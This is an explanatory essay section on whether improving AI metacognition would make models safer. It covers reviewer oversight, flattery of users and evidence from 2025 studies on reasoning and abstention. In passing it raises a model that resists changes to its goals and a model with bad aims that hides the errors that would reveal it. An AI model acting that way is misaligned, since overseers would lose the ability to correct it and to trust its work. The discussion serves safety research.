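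### Would better metacognition make AI safer?

Some alignment researchers want developers to deliberately improve models' metacognition. They think one likely route to disaster is that people use AI to help with alignment research and accept "slop", meaning plausible work with errors that neither the AI nor its users notice. They expect a model to produce less slop, and to flatter its users less, if it tracks which of its conclusions are provisional, looks for the best case against its own view and rechecks its logic when needed.

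Their second argument is about behaviour. A model with broadly good aims may still act badly in unusual situations. If it stopped to examine a questionable plan, it could reject actions that conflict with most of its training and instructions, much as people often restrain an impulse they would regret. This could matter more once models have lasting memory, because a model might then notice and resist changes to its goals.

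The same researchers acknowledge that these skills would make AI more capable in general and could bring self-improving systems closer. They also accept that better metacognition doesn't create good values. It would help a system with bad aims pursue them more competently, and it might remove the small mistakes that would have revealed the problem. They reply that developers have commercial reasons to build more reliable models anyway, so it is better for error-catching to improve early. They present this as a judgement about likely effects, not as something they have shown. One sceptical response is that flattery comes from training on people's approval and would continue however well a model monitored itself.

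There is some evidence that models could monitor their own reasoning better. In 2025, Priyanka Kargupta and others compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems, and found that people spent more of their effort monitoring and directing their thinking. The models could do this too but often didn't, and prompting them to reason in a more structured way helped in some cases and hurt in others. *AbstentionBench*, also from 2025, includes questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information. Models trained to reason were often worse than others at declining to answer, and some expressed doubt while reasoning but then replied confidently.

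Better metacognition in the producer helps it find and fix its own errors, so the gains in safety and capability are largely the same. Better metacognition in a weaker reviewer is easier to separate from capability. In the example at the start of this section, giving the reviewer perfect self-knowledge cut residual error from 2.7% to 0.8% without making it answer any more questions correctly, but still left 400 cases for someone else to decide.

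Researchers could test for this separation directly by training a reviewer to report its uncertainty better. They would then measure how many more of a fixed producer's errors it caught at the same false-alarm rate, and whether it had become better at solving the problems itself. If it caught more errors but was no better at solving the problems, that would support the claim that developers can improve oversight without making the reviewer more capable at the task.
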